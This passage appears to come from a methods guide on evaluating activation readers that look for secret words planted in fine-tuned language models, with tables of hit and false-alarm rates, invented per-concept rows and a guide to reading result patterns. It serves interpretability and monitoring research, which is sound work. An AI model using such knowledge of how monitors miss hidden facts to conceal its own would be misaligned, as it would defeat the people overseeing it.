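| Activation reader and version | Oracle trained on the original model |
| Target models | 20 with a planted secret, 60 with similar fine-tuning and no secret |
| Layer, token window, strength, temperature | Layer 22, last 20 tokens, strength 1, temperature 1.0 |
| Wordings, in full | Three, with the order of any options |
| Positive control for each wording | 14/15, 13/15 and 4/15 (third wording dropped) |
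| Most common answer on null inputs | "A password", 7/60 |
| False alarms | 9/60 (95% interval 7–27%) |
| Hits on planted secrets | 12/20 (95% interval 36–81%) |
| Hits under the other wording | 10/20 |
| Text-only model | 1/20 |
| Average top share, real and null inputs | 70% and 45% |
| Filter | 8 of 10 answers agree: hits 6/20, false alarms 1/60 |
| Assumed base rate | 1 in 20 |
| Share of positive reports that are right | 17%, or 49% with the filter (15% at the upper limit) |
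| Not covered | Any secret that is not a single word |

A second table has one row for each concept. Here are three invented rows, with null inputs taken from models that hide other words.

| Concept | Hits | Same answer on null inputs | Text-only hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| moon | 27/30 | 2/60 | 0/30 |
| book | 24/30 | 45/60 | 0/30 |
| leaf | 2/30 | 0/60 | 0/30 |

The average hit rate of 59% isn't representative of any of these words. The oracle identifies "moon" reliably and nearly always misses "leaf". It names "book" almost as often for models that don't hide the word as for models that do.

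### Reading patterns of results

| Pattern | Most likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement on real inputs, and the same answer just as often on null inputs | A default answer | Give the answer no weight |
| High agreement on both, but on different answers | The activations affect the answer, which may still be wrong | Check accuracy on planted facts |
| High accuracy, matched by the text-only model | The transcript is enough to answer | Test facts that the text doesn't contain |
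| High accuracy, few false alarms, text-only model near chance | The oracle can detect facts of this kind | Use it for similar concepts, with the same wording |
| No false alarms and no hits | The oracle can't use the question, or always abstains | Repeat the positive control |
| One wording works and another fails | The failed wording is unsuitable | Ignore negative results from that wording |
| Accuracy near chance, high AUROC | The threshold is in the wrong place | Set a new one on development concepts |
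| Good average, one concept near zero | A blind spot, or a hard concept | Test another oracle on the same concept |
| Many hits and many false alarms | The oracle reports secrets too readily | Compare rates over many models, or add a filter |

A pattern of no false alarms and no hits is easy to mistake for caution. *RoboBugBench* describes similar faults in its own checks of repaired software, including a test meant to show that the robot was working, which a stationary robot could pass. One of its measuring tools had also started to give the same result every time while still passing its own tests. The benchmark's rule is that a check that can end up always giving the same result is worse than no check. The form for an activation reader should therefore always show the positive control beside the false alarm rate.

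A free description can also identify its activation but hardly distinguish true claims from false ones, as has already been seen in a natural language autoencoder. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* recommends testing each description against other descriptions that are equally specific, so that vague descriptions gain no advantage.

The people who judge the answers can also find meaning where there is none. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction in the language model BERT. They found a pattern for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Graders, whether people or models, should therefore not know which of an activation reader's answers came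 from null inputs.
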